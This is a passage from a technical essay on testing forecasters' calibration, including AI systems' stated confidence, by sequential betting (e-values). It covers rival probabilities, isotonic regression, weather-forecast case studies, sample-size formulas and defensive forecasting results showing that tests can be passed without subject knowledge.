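per answer. This is her growth rate. It is positive only if r is above 14.5 percent. A system with a true error rate of 12 percent is overconfident, but it will usually escape, because her capital shrinks by about 2 percent per answer in a typical run. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is only about one in five at best, and most of that chance comes from lucky streaks near the start.

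This is consistent with the earlier result that any q on the correct side of p gives a favourable bet. With an error rate of 12 percent the expected factor is 1.022, so her expected capital after 1,000 answers is in the billions. Nearly all of that average comes from a few runs with extraordinary gains. In a typical run she ends with about a billionth of her starting capital because she bets too much, even though she is right about the direction of the error.

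The table gives her capital after 100 answers at 0.9, for different choices of q and different numbers of errors.

| Rival probability q | Error rate above which capital grows | 10 errors | 12 errors | 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 11.0% | 0.82 | 1.23 | 6.4 |
| 0.85 | 12.4% | 0.34 | 0.85 | 34 |
| 0.80 | 14.5% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 85 |
| 0.70 | 18.6% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 6.5 |

In each column with miscalibration, the largest capital belongs to the q that equals the observed frequency. This follows from the link with the logarithmic score, which rewards the true probability most. A timid bettor with q = 0.88 gains only slowly when the error rate is 12 percent. When it is 20 percent, she does no better than a bettor who overshoots with q = 0.70, which is as far below the observed frequency of 0.80 as the stated 0.90 is above it.

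A bettor who instead tried to maximise her expected capital would ruin herself. At an error rate of 12 percent, the expected factor is 1 + 0.02L, which is highest at the largest permitted L, 10 (q = 0). With that bet, the first right answer would take all her capital. Ramdas and colleagues call this betting the farm. She could never recover, so the test could not reject even on overwhelming later evidence. They recommend maximising the expected logarithm instead, which John Kelly made popular in a 1956 paper. A bettor who does this never makes a bet that could lose all her capital. As α becomes small, this criterion also minimises the expected time to reach the threshold when the outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution.

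The bettor doesn't know the true error rate, though, and can't choose q with hindsight. If she could set q to the observed frequency after the test, her capital would never end below 1, and the proof that the bets are fair would no longer hold. Picking the best row of the table after seeing the errors is a milder form of the same mistake.

### Learning q from the record

One valid way to use several values of q is to split the money among them in advance. Suppose the bettor opens four accounts with 0.25 in each, one for each row of the table, and moves no money between them. After 20 errors in 100 answers, the accounts hold 33 in total, well past the threshold. However long the record grows, the total is always at least a quarter of what the best single q would have earned. After 12 errors in 100 answers, the total is 0.55, but from then on a growing share of the money is in the accounts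 whose q fits the system.

With this method of mixtures, the combined accounts behave like one bettor whose q is an average of the four values, weighted by how much each account holds at the time. Values that have predicted well get more weight, so the bettor learns from the past. A mixture can also cover infinitely many values of q. A bettor who does not know whether to expect overconfidence or underconfidence can put half her money on each.

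She can also estimate the frequency from the answers so far and bet on the estimate. The raw frequency will not do. If the first three answers are right, it is 100 percent, and a bettor who used q = 1 would lose everything on the next error. The usual repair is to smooth the estimate with invented outcomes. For example, she could pretend that the system had already answered ten questions at 0.9 and got nine right:

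q = (9 + right answers so far)/(10 + answers so far).

She then begins at q = 0.9, which amounts to no bet, and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. After 70 answers with 14 errors she has about 4.1, compared with 22 for the bettor who fixed q at 0.8. After 140 answers with 28 errors she has about 64 and has comfortably rejected calibration. Learning q delays the rejection, but it also protects her from a bad guess. She will eventually detect an error rate of 12 percent, which the bettor with q fixed at 0.8 will not.

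### Isotonic regression and the safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Most systems state many different probabilities, so the bettor needs a curve that turns every stated p into a rival probability q. The record may contain only one or two claims at any exact value, so Henzi and colleagues estimate the whole curve by isotonic regression, which assumes only that q does not fall as p rises. Among all such curves, the method chooses the one with the best logarithmic score on the data. Suppose a system made equal numbers of claims at 0.7 and 0.8, and 72 percent of the first group and 68 percent of the second came true. The observed frequency falls as p rises, so the method pools the two groups and gives both a q of 0.70. The resulting curve is a staircase, and the height of each step is the observed frequency in one pooled group. In effect, the data determine the bins, which removes the choice of bins that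 made the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test so erratic.

A new p may fall where the staircase has no data, or on a step with a frequency of 0 or 1. One solution is to fit the curve twice, once with the new claim entered as true and once with it entered as false. If the fitted values at p are g₁ and g₀, the rival probability is

q = g₁/(g₁ + 1 − g₀).

With g₁ = 0.85 and g₀ = 0.78, for instance, q is 0.79. Before any data arrive, the rule sets q to 0.5.

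The paper applies this idea to a fixed batch of independent claims with no natural order, such as claims about a bank's customers. A bettor who learns as she goes earns different amounts depending on the order of the claims, so an analyst could shuffle the file until the capital passed 20. The average capital over all orders is an e-value, though the largest is not, and Henzi and colleagues take the average as their ideal test. When claims carry dates, the problem mostly disappears, since an analyst would struggle to justify any order but the chronological one.

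They prove that the ideal test has power against every failure of calibration in sense (b). For n claims, the expected logarithm of the e-value is at least

nD − C√n log n.

Here D is the growth rate of the best non-decreasing curve, C is a constant, and the second term bounds the loss from having to learn that curve. D is 0 if the forecaster is calibrated and positive otherwise. Because n grows faster than √n log n, the first term eventually exceeds the second whenever D is positive. A miscalibrated forecaster has a positive D even if the true frequency sometimes falls as p rises. No non-decreasing curve can match the true frequencies in that case, but some non-decreasing curve still predicts better than the stated probabilities.

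Nobody can run the ideal test on a realistic data set, because even ten claims can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Henzi and colleagues give a practical algorithm that fits the isotonic curve to a random part of the claims, usually half, and uses that curve to bet on the rest. It repeats this for many random splits and averages the resulting capital. To keep q away from 0 and 1, it adds half a true claim and half a false one to each step of the curve.

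The practical version has less power than the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test, mainly because it has to estimate q. When Henzi and colleagues used the true probabilities as rivals, which no analyst could do with real data, the sequential test performed about as well as Hosmer-Lemeshow. Betting on only half of the data reduced power by less than estimating q did. With more than 2,000 observations, the practical version reliably detected a distortion that earlier authors had classed as slight.

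On the Taiwanese credit card records, the e-value for the original default model was 7 × 10²⁸, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. After a correction by isotonic regression, the e-value was 20.04, just over the threshold of 20 for rejecting calibration at the 5 percent level. A smoother correction, which averaged the regression over 100 resampled data sets, lowered it to 6.14. The 20.04 result deserves little weight as a rejection, because whether the corrected model passes depends on how the data are randomly split. When Henzi and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with new random splits, averaging over 10,000 splits each time, nearly all the e-values fell between 16 and 27. Every value in that range is still moderate evidence against calibration, so the conclusion varies far less than the ordinary test's did when the bins changed.

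The power theorem applies to batches, and the paper leaves a sequential version to future work. But a bettor can already refit the isotonic curve after every outcome and use it to bet on the next claim. Ville's inequality still bounds the probability of a false alarm, as long as she never uses an outcome before betting on it.

### Bets on numerical forecasts

For a forecast of temperature or inflation, the bettor bets on Z, the probability integral transform, which is uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecast distribution is right. She chooses a rival density f for Z instead of a rival probability, and multiplies her capital by f(Z). The area under any density is 1, so f(Z) has an expected value of 1 when Z is uniform, which makes it an e-value. Suppose she suspects that temperatures tend to be higher than forecast and chooses f(z) = 2z, which favours large values. The forecast in the previous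 section that gave Z = 0.84 would multiply her capital by 1.68, and a Z of 0.2 would multiply it by 0.4.

Arnold and colleagues give the bettor two ways to learn f from earlier values of Z. The first uses the beta family, which has two parameters that she re-estimates after each forecast. Its densities can slope up or down, form a hump or form a U, which are the usual shapes when forecasts are biased, too wide or too narrow. The second uses a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram of past values, which can take any shape but needs more data. In both versions she places no bets on the first ten forecasts. With the kernel estimate she also holds back part of her capital each time, so that a value of Z in a region without earlier data cannot bankrupt her.

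Their simulations drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and gave the forecasts errors of various sizes in centre and spread. Each of the 5,000 runs had up to 360 forecasts. They compared the betting tests with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard one-look test based on the largest gap between the observed distribution of Z and the uniform one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, but both betting tests were better at detecting a wrong spread. The beta bets usually outperformed the kernel bets, though the difference was smaller in longer records. Overall, the betting tests had similar power to the established ones, provided the analyst rejected as soon as the capital reached 20. They rejected less often if she looked only at the capital after the last forecast.

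The weather study used 22 German stations, with forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation one to three days ahead. Arnold and colleagues took the 50 runs that the European weather centre makes from slightly different starting conditions, and converted them into full distributions with statistical models that they had fitted to data from 2002 to 2008. They tested these corrected forecasts on roughly 1,900 days between 2009 and March 2014, and the bettor spent the first 366 days only learning the shape of f. (Forecasts two or three days ahead overlap, so simply multiplying all their factors no longer works.)

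Betting against the raw runs began after the same 366 days, and the tests then rejected calibration very quickly. For one-day forecasts on the North Sea island of Helgoland, a version of the test for ranks took the capital past 100 million within 19 forecasts for precipitation, 24 for wind and 37 for temperature. The corrected forecasts were better but still often miscalibrated. The capital for Mannheim's two-day precipitation forecasts climbed steadily to 100,000 because the forecast distributions were consistently too narrow.

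At Helgoland, the capital for the corrected one-day temperature forecasts rose in the first half of most years and levelled off in the second. Temperatures were higher than forecast from January to June, while the forecasts for the rest of the year were fairly well calibrated. The statistical model had separate settings for April to September and October to March, which did not match the timing of this error. An overall histogram of Z shows the bias but not when it occurred.

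The wind forecasts for Schwerin show most clearly what an analyst gains by watching the capital over time. At the end of the study, the histogram of Z was nearly flat and the capital was close to 0, as if the forecasts had been calibrated. But at the end of 2011, the capital had been more than 10 million. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the histogram. The bettor kept betting against the old bias after the switch and lost her winnings, but the rejection still stands. Although Schwerin is one of a few stations that the paper singles out, allowing for this selection hardly weakens the result. Even across all 66 series of one-day forecasts, the chance that the capital would reach 10 million on any of them if all were calibrated is below one in 100,000.

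### Earlier versions of the idea

Ville called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it limits the chance that a gambler who starts with 1 will ever win the casino's entire capital. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies together ratios of two probabilities, as the bettor does. In his 1947 book he suggested in passing that one could estimate the rival from the data so far. Philip Dawid brought the approach to forecasting in 1984 with his prequential principle, that one should judge a forecaster only by the probabilities stated and the outcomes that followed, not by what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently. In 1993 Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid showed that the standardised sum of the errors Y − p is approximately normal in long records under weak conditions, even if the outcomes depend on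 each other. That result allows an ordinary test of forecasts made in sequence, but only at a look planned in advance. Glenn Shafer's 2021 paper *Testing by betting* argued that statisticians should report the bettor's winnings themselves as a measure of evidence. Interest in the field was already growing quickly by then, in a surge that Ramdas and colleagues date to around 2017.

### Capital below the threshold

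Wald's test has an upper and a lower boundary, and the analyst stops and accepts the null hypothesis if the ratio falls to the lower one. The betting test has no lower boundary, so the analyst reaches no conclusion while the capital is below 1/α. She can wait for more outcomes or stop testing.

Low capital still provides some information. The bettor who used q = 0.8 and saw 7 errors in 70 answers has a capital of 0.08, so the record is 13 times as probable if the system is right 90 percent of the time as it is if the system is right 80 percent of the time. That is good evidence for 0.9 over 0.8, but it is not evidence that the system is calibrated, because the bettor has tried only one alternative.

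Suppose the system had made no errors in the 70 answers. A calibrated system has less than one chance in a thousand of such a record, yet her capital would be only 0.0003, far lower than with 7 errors, because she bet on overconfidence and the system would be underconfident. A bettor with q = 0.95 would have ended the same 70 answers with a capital of 44 and rejected calibration.

If she had put half her money on each of the two rivals, she would have finished with 22 and also rejected the stated probabilities. But if the system were overconfident and made 14 errors, splitting her money would leave her with 11 instead of 22, and she would have to wait for more answers.

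## How many outcomes it takes to detect miscalibration

How long the bettor has to wait depends mainly on how fast her capital grows. Suppose that every claim has the same stated probability p and the same true frequency r, and that she uses the same rival probability q throughout. Each true claim adds log(q/p) to the logarithm of her capital, and each false one adds log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms. Her growth rate is therefore

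r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The slope of this expression in q is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below r and negative when it is above. A bettor who knows r does best by betting on it, and her growth rate is then

D(r, p) = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if r equals p and positive otherwise.

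To reject calibration, the logarithm of her capital has to reach log(1/α), which is about 3.0 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It rises by D(r, p) per outcome on average, so the number of outcomes she needs is roughly

n ≈ log(1/α) / D(r, p).

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any sequential test needs at least log(1/α)/D outcomes on average to reject a miscalibrated system, if the test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α and is certain to reject such a system eventually. The proof assumes independent outcomes from a single distribution. Detection will usually take longer when outcomes depend on each other.

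### Small gaps

If r is close to p, the divergence is approximately

D(r, p) ≈ (r − p)² / (2p(1 − p)),

so at the 5 percent level n is about 6p(1 − p)/(r − p)². The gap enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the number of outcomes. A system that says 70 percent and is right 71 percent of the time would take about 12,500 outcomes to reject. The false alarm rate matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. Lowering α from 5 percent to 1 percent raises n by 54 percent, whatever the gap.

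The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where outcomes are most variable. Detecting a frequency five percentage points below the stated probability takes about 600 outcomes when that probability is 50 percent and 245 when it is 90 percent. The table gives exact values of D, the resulting number of outcomes at the 5 percent level, and the number from the small-gap formula.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Growth rate D | Outcomes needed | Small-gap formula |
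|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.0444 | 67 | 54 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.0122 | 245 | 216 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.0051 | 582 | 575 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.0132 | 228 | 148 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0141 | 213 | 74 |

The small-gap formula is accurate for probabilities in the middle of the range but not near 0 and 1, where a gap of a point or two is large relative to the stated risk. It also gives the same number of outcomes for overconfidence and underconfidence, although one can be harder to detect than the other. If a system's stated confidence is 90 percent and it is right 95 percent of the time, the exact calculation gives 179 outcomes, compared with 245 if it is right 85 percent of the time.

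These figures are rough averages for a bettor who already knows r, and individual runs vary widely. For the system that reports 90 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the wait is about 60 outcomes, nearly as large as the average. The true average is a few outcomes longer than 67 because her capital jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

### Rare events

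In the last row of the table, a system that puts a risk at one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred fails after only about 213 outcomes. About two of those 213 claims would be true, so the evidence against the system depends entirely on about two events.

With q = 0.01, each true claim multiplies the bettor's capital by 10 and each false one reduces it by 0.9 percent. One event can't take her capital from 1 to 20, but two can if both occur within the first 179 claims. A calibrated system has a 1.4 percent chance of two or more events in that many claims, so the rejection is statistically sound. However, it depends on both events having been resolved correctly. If someone later finds that one of them did not meet the question's written criteria, correcting that outcome divides her capital by about 10 and leaves little evidence against calibration. An analyst who rejects calibration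 from so few events should check how each was resolved before publishing.

For small risks, the number of events needed to detect miscalibration depends almost entirely on the ratio of the true risk to the stated one. A tenfold understatement takes about two events to detect, a fivefold one about four, and a twofold one about 15 or 16. The rarer the events, the more claims it takes to observe that many. Detecting that a stated 1 percent is really 2 percent takes nearly 800 claims, while detecting that a stated 0.1 percent is really 0.2 percent takes about 7,700.

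Overstated risks are even harder to detect. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.1 percent to events that never happen. Even a bettor who stakes everything against each event gains only 0.1 percent per bet, so she needs about 3,000 bets to multiply her money by 20. A few hundred outcomes may therefore be enough to catch a system that badly underestimates rare dangers, but not one that exaggerates them.

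### The cost of not knowing the true frequency

A real bettor has to guess r or learn it. If she bets with a rival probability q, her growth rate is D(r, p) − D(r, q), so a wrong guess lowers it by the divergence between r and q. Because this divergence grows roughly as the square of the distance between them, a cautious guess lowers the growth rate only a little. If a system reports 90 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, a bettor who goes only halfway, to q = 0.85, still gets 80 percent of the best possible growth rate and needs about 85 outcomes instead of 67.

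She can avoid guessing by splitting her money over all values of q, as in the method of mixtures. With one standard choice of weights, the logarithm of her capital after n outcomes is never more than

½ log(n + 1) + log 2

below that of the best fixed q in hindsight, a bound that Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, take from the theory of investment portfolios. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) finds the same cost of half a logarithm for yes/no outcomes. The bound holds for every possible record, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

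To be sure of rejecting, she therefore needs nD to exceed log(1/α) by this amount. If a fifth of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are wrong, she needs about 140 answers instead of 67. For the other systems in the table, she needs 2.2 to 2.5 times as many outcomes. As a rule of thumb, learning r from scratch more than doubles the number of outcomes needed.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of answers needed. The bettor who began with ten invented answers, nine of them right, would reach 20 after about 110 real answers if a fifth of the real ones were wrong. She started close to the stated probability, which is a reasonable first guess at the true frequency unless the system is wildly wrong. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, a 2026 paper, applies the same idea by combining a mixture spread evenly over all permitted bets with one that concentrates on small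 bets. The combined bettor loses capital much more slowly while the forecaster is right, at a rate of order log log n instead of log n, and still achieves the best long-run growth rate if the forecaster is wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues show that, at a fixed α, the average wait must grow at least as fast as (1/D) log log(1/D) for nearly all gaps as D shrinks towards 0. The log log(1/D) factor changes little in practice. It is about 1.1 for the system that says 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time, and about 2.1 for the one that says 70 percent and is right 71 percent of the time.

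### The price of a tolerance margin

If the null hypothesis allows a margin, the bettor has to bet against the probability within it that is closest to the system's actual accuracy, instead of the stated probability. Suppose a system says 90 percent, is right 80 percent of the time, and the analyst tolerates three points of overconfidence. The growth rate is then D(0.80, 0.87), or 0.0191, and the number of outcomes needed rises from 67 to 157. Most of the increase comes from the gap shrinking from ten points to seven, which by itself would roughly double the requirement. The rest comes from outcomes being more variable at 87 percent than at 90.

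A margin adds many more outcomes when the system's error is only slightly larger than the margin. With the same three-point margin, a system that says 90 percent and is right 85 percent of the time takes about 1,770 outcomes to reject, instead of 245 with no margin, because only two points of its error lie outside the margin. A three-point margin is therefore too wide for an analyst who expects a few hundred outcomes and wants to detect errors of five points, because she would almost certainly reach no conclusion.

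A margin expressed as a ratio suits rare events better, and the number of extra claims it requires is more manageable. If the analyst tolerates a true risk of up to three times the stated 0.1 percent, rejecting a system whose true risk is 1 percent takes about 590 claims, compared with 213 without a margin. The case against the system then rests on about six events instead of two, so a single disputed resolution matters less.

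### Sequential tests against fixed-sample tests

For the system that is 60 percent confident and right 55 percent of the time, an ordinary one-sided test that checks the results once needs about 600 outcomes to detect the miscalibration with 80 percent power. A bettor who knows r can check at any time and needs nearly the same number on average. She finishes within about 450 outcomes in half of all runs, but some runs take much longer. By 600 outcomes she has rejected calibration in only about 65 percent of runs, and she has to be prepared to continue to about 850 to reach 80 percent power. A sequential test is therefore a good choice if outcomes keep arriving and an early answer is valuable, but a worse one if the record will end at 600.

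Simulations generally find a larger gap, because the tester has to work out from the data what to bet on. This is the main reason the safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test had lower power than the classical version. Henzi and colleagues tried using a third, a half and two thirds of the data to estimate the rival probabilities, and the rest for betting. When miscalibration was slight, the capital grew faster if they used more data for estimation, since a poorly estimated q often falls on the wrong side of p. When it was severe, using less worked better. They do not regard the loss of power as a problem, because analysts often apply Hosmer-Lemeshow tests to very large data sets, where critics complain that the tests reject even acceptable models. That is a fair defence for a bank with 30,000 customers, but it is less helpful to someone with 300 resolved forecasts.

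Arnold and colleagues found that betting tests that could stop early lost little power. But their forecasts were about quantities, which carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes, and their best betting strategy had only two parameters to estimate. When they tested the narrower hypothesis that Z tends to be at least as large as a uniform variable, the ordinary test was more powerful overall.

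The least favourable results for sequential methods come from a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Assessing the Benefits of Save Anytime-Valid Inference for Macroeconomic Data* (Kulane, 2023), which compared two forecasters by their Brier scores instead of testing one for calibration. It compared the Diebold-Mariano test, the usual one-look test of whether two forecasters' average scores differ, with a confidence sequence. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals that all contain the true difference simultaneously with 95 percent probability, however many outcomes arrive. When the average scores differed by 0.05, the Diebold-Mariano test detected the difference with high power from 200 observations, while the confidence sequence needed nearly 500. In another simulation, with correlated outcomes, the confidence sequence needed 600 observations and the Diebold-Mariano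 test needed fewer than 200.

Choe and Ramdas, who developed these confidence sequences, concluded that anytime-valid methods need no larger samples. But according to Kulane, they based this on a simulation with 10,000 observations, or 833 years of monthly economic data. His own results may overstate how many extra outcomes calibration tests need. The confidence sequence produced no false alarms in his simulations, so it was far stricter than its nominal 5 percent level required, and a test designed for one forecaster's stated probabilities can need fewer outcomes. When he checked the ordinary test after every four observations, its false alarm rate rose to 27 percent.

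### Anytime validity at no cost

Koning and van Meer (2025) argue in *Anytime Validity is Free* that an analyst who has planned a final sample size N can avoid all of this loss of power. Their example has 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a null hypothesis that the mean is 0, and a true mean of 0.3. The ordinary test rejects with 91 percent probability. A bettor who knows the true mean rejects within the 100 observations with 79 percent probability, and one who has to learn it along the way does so with only 47 percent probability. The growth rate in this example is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, almost the same as for a system that says 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time, so the comparison should roughly hold for 100 of that system's answers.

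Their alternative is to compute, at each point, the probability that the ordinary test will reject after all N observations, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. This probability starts at α. Under the null hypothesis its expected change at each step is zero, like that of the bettor's capital, so the analyst can monitor it as often as she likes. After the last observation it is 1 if the ordinary test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so the sequential test has the same power at N as the ordinary one.

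For 100 answers given at 90 percent confidence, the ordinary one-sided test rejects calibration if 16 or more are wrong. A calibrated system has a 4.0 percent chance of making that many errors, and a system that is right 80 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance. Suppose a system makes ten errors in its first 50 answers. The test will then reject if there are at least six more in the remaining 50. A calibrated system would have a 38 percent chance of making that many, so the running value has risen from 0.04 to 0.38. If the sixteenth error comes at answer 80, the running value reaches 1 and the analyst can reject immediately, because the last 20 answers cannot change the result.

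She can also stop at 0.38 and use it as the significance level for a fresh test on new questions. Koning and van Meer call this optional continuation, and it corresponds to multiplying e-values in the betting version. The overall false alarm rate stays at or below 4.0 percent because the expected value of the running number under the null hypothesis still equals its starting value.

If the system makes 15 errors in its 100 answers, the method's running value ends at 0, and no later outcomes can raise it. A bettor with q = 0.8 would have a capital of about 1.5 at the same point and could continue betting. Koning and van Meer give this drawback as one reason they do not recommend that everyone switch to tests of this kind. They also prove that the usual betting test is approximately what their construction yields when N is very large and α is very small. The bettor loses power at 100 observations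 because her strategy is in effect suited to a much longer record.

The method is also harder to apply to calibration because the analyst can't compute the chance that the final test will reject without knowing which probabilities the system will state for the remaining claims, and the null hypothesis does not determine those. Koning and van Meer warn that when a null hypothesis allows many distributions, it is not always clear how to choose the underlying tests. This problem does not arise if the system has already answered a fixed set of questions and reported its confidence in each answer, and graders are working through the answers one by one. For a forecasting system that will face new questions next month, N and the future probabilities are both unknown, so betting is the more natural method.

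### Planning for subjects and confidence levels

Most people who check an AI system want to know where it is miscalibrated, which takes more data because each group of answers tested separately needs its own outcomes. Detecting that answers given at 90 percent confidence are right only 85 percent of the time takes about 560 outcomes if the analyst has to learn r. Doing so separately in ten subjects takes 5,600, or about 7,600 if she divides α by ten to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent. Testing five confidence levels in each subject makes 50 groups and takes about 45,000 outcomes with the same kind of correction, even if every level is as easy to test as 90 percent. Most of the increase comes from the number of groups, and the rest from the correction for multiple tests.

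These totals assume groups of equal size. If one subject accounts for 2 percent of the questions, the system has to answer 28,000 questions before the analyst has 560 in that subject, and the system's calibration may well have changed by then.

The analyst can use less data by testing only whether the system is miscalibrated in at least one group. One bettor can use a different q for each group and multiply all her factors into a single capital, so evidence from different groups adds up. But she also has to learn a separate frequency for each group. In the invented record of 1,000 claims in the first section, a bettor who knew all ten observed frequencies in advance would have raised the logarithm of her capital by 8.1, far more than the 3.0 needed for rejection. Some of that gain comes from hindsight, since ten frequencies fitted after the fact would give about 5 even for a calibrated system.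 Learning the ten frequencies from scratch could reduce the gain by up to 30, so she is not guaranteed to make money on this record.

A bettor who learns one number instead, such as how far to pull every stated probability towards 50 percent, loses much less while learning and can still exploit the flattened pattern in that record, but she will miss other kinds of miscalibration. Earlier data can help her decide what to look for. If a pilot set of 200 answers suggests overconfidence in law and underconfidence in chemistry, she can fix her rival probabilities for those two subjects and start betting with the next question, as long as she never bets on the pilot answers.

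## What passing a test shows, and how a forecaster can pass without knowledge

A forecaster passes a sequential test as long as the bettor's capital stays below 20. This means that the bettor's rival probabilities have never beaten the forecaster's stated ones by 3.0 points or more in total logarithmic score. How much a pass shows about the forecaster depends on how good the rival probabilities were and whether he knew how the bettor would choose them. If he did, he can pass without knowing anything about the subject.

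### Expecting to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, which does not guarantee that he will be. Such a forecaster's probabilities all come from one joint distribution over everything that might happen, and he updates them each day on what he has observed. Suppose he forecasts rain, and we select a set of days, deciding whether to include each day before anyone knows its weather. He gives probability 1 to the claim that, in the long run, the share of rainy days in the set will match his average forecast for them. For example, if the set consists of the days on which he said about 30 percent, he is certain that it will rain on about 30 percent of them in the long run.

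That certainty is a fact about his beliefs, not about the weather. Suppose that over many days the maximum temperature has exceeded his stated median 80 percent of the time. Under his own distribution, each day's chance of exceeding the median is one half whatever happened before, so he has to attribute the record to bad luck. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of himself. A forecaster who corrects his probabilities in response to such a record is, strictly speaking, incoherent.

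No distribution can justify the certainty by being calibrated on every possible sequence, as Oakes (1985) shows in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his example, the chance of rain is x + 0.5 if the forecast x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x otherwise. The chance of rain is therefore 80 percent when the forecast is 0.3 and 30 percent when it is 0.7, and no forecast ever equals the resulting chance. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, recounts a simpler construction by Dawid in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

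### Passing by randomising

Both constructions need weather that responds to the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster draw his forecast at random. An adversary who controls the weather may know the probability of each possible forecast and the whole past record, but she must choose today's weather before she sees today's draw. The forecaster can then make his stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as he likes in the long run, for any sequence of weather, without knowing anything about the weather.

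Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that he first presented in 1995. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including any probabilities she uses to randomise, he could work out the chance of rain each day and state it rounded to one of N values. He would then be calibrated apart from rounding and luck, so every strategy of the adversary has a good reply. Because the game is finite and both players may randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the much stronger result that one randomised strategy of the forecaster does equally well against all of hers. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for a gap of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. According to Hart, many editors rejected the paper on the calibration theorem without review because the result "cannot be true",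 and it came out seven years after the technical report.

The theorem concerns long-run averages, though, and a sequential test can reject a forecaster after 40 outcomes. A persistent gap of 0.1 over 1,000 outcomes would usually be more than enough to reject. So the theorem does not by itself show that an ignorant forecaster can pass a betting test that is monitored continuously.

### Defensive forecasting

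Vovk and colleagues showed that he can survive, provided he knows how the bettor would respond to each probability he might state. Let S(p) be the number of tickets that she will buy if he states p, with a negative number meaning that she sells. Her capital then changes by

S(p) × (Y − p).

Suppose S is a continuous function of p. If S is zero at some p, he states that p, and she makes no bet. If she would buy at every price, he states 1, and she pays 1 for tickets worth at most 1. If she would sell at every price, he states 0, and she sells tickets for nothing. One of these three cases must hold, because a continuous function cannot change sign without being zero in between. Her capital cannot rise in any of them, so it never reaches 20, whatever the outcomes.

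For example, suppose the record so far has led the bettor to the rule q = 0.12 + 0.8p. The table gives the factor by which the next outcome would multiply her capital.

| Stated p | Rival q | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.91 |

The tester would bet against the event if the forecast were 0.9 and for it if the forecast were 0.3. She makes no bet when the forecast p satisfies p = 0.12 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.6. The forecaster states 0.6 because she won't bet at that value, and does so without having read the question.

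The forecaster states the bettor's own rival probability, so his forecasts are good if her rule is good, though he adds nothing to them, and can be absurd if her rule is crude. Vovk and colleagues work out the case where she tests only claim (a), that the average is right. The forecaster then states 1 whenever the number of true claims so far exceeds the sum of his probabilities, and 0 whenever it falls short of that sum. The two totals never differ by more than 1, so he passes her test although he claims certainty every time. Any test of individual probabilities would refute him at his first mistake.

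A bettor who places separate bets on each region of stated probabilities forces the forecaster to be approximately calibrated in sense (b). In a simplified version of the resulting rule, the forecaster looks for a p at which past errors at nearby probabilities balance out. Vovk and colleagues tried this rule on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, and its forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, and rose once the ones began, but stayed around 0.5 for a while on the way up. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) obtains many other versions of calibration with the same method, which it describes as correcting past mistakes instead of foreseeing anything.

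Requiring S to be continuous excludes tests that sort probabilities into bins, because the stake jumps at the edge of a bin. Suppose the bettor buys one ticket if p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. No p makes her stake zero, but the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5. If the claim is true, she gains 0.501 at the first price or loses 0.5 at the second. If it is false, she loses 0.499 or gains 0.5. Her average gain is 0.0005 in both cases, and he can shrink it by moving the two numbers closer together. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the general randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing the bettor's stakes.

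### How far the problem extends

The same difficulty affects tests that don't involve betting. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a theorem about all tests that meet two conditions, as Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in their survey *Calibration*. The test must reach a verdict after a finite number of outcomes, and it must have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows the test and is allowed to randomise can then pass it with the same chance on every sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the events.

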